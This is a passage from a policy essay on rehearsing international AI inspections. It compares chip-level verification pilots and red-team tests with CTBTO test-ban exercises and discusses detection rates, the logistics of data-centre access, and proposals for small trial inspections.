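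### Tests of parts, but no full rehearsal

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have rehearsed an AI inspection, either at full scale or as a tabletop exercise between governments. The closest equivalents are technical tests. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system that repeats some of the computations of one rack of AI chips to check what the chips were doing. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in promoting this work, and its description includes no results.

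These projects resemble the CTBTO's tests of single techniques, such as its noble gas trials in Slovakia. They are valuable, and in one way they can be better than any CTBTO test, because researchers can carry out real AI training of the kind a treaty might forbid and repeat it hundreds of times, while nobody can set off a nuclear explosion to test an inspection team. If Kimpson's 188 episodes were independent, detecting all 188 would put the lower limit of the true success rate at about 98 percent, compared with 5 percent for the single success in Jordan. The episodes were not fully independent, since they came from one set of recordings and a few strategies the researcher chose, but repeated tests of this kind can at least measure how often a method works.

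This weakens the case that only a full rehearsal can reveal faults. Engineers could find many faults in sensors and software by testing a single rack, at a small fraction of the cost of a full exercise. A full-size site may produce new faults, though. With four servers to a rack, the example data centre would have more than 3,000 racks, with far more cables to check and false alarms to sort out.

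Technical tests also leave out most of what went wrong in the test ban exercises, such as bad fuel, unclear rules and reluctant landowners. An AI inspection would have its own versions of these problems, which sensor tests will not reveal. A private company's security guard may have no instructions to admit foreign officials, or the only engineer who can open the server cages may be on holiday. The two governments may also find that they interpret "access" differently.

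Researchers seem to agree that more practical experience is needed. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the proposed methods. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing with governments and industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* goes further and proposes trial inspections of data centres.

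Such trials could be much smaller than the exercise in Namibia. A company could agree to admit a team at an unannounced time within a year, and an observer could record how many hours passed between the call announcing the inspection and an inspector reading the first serial number. The company's lawyers, guards and engineers would do their normal jobs, and it would have real secrets to protect. The main limitation is that the trial would not involve a government determined to keep the inspectors out.
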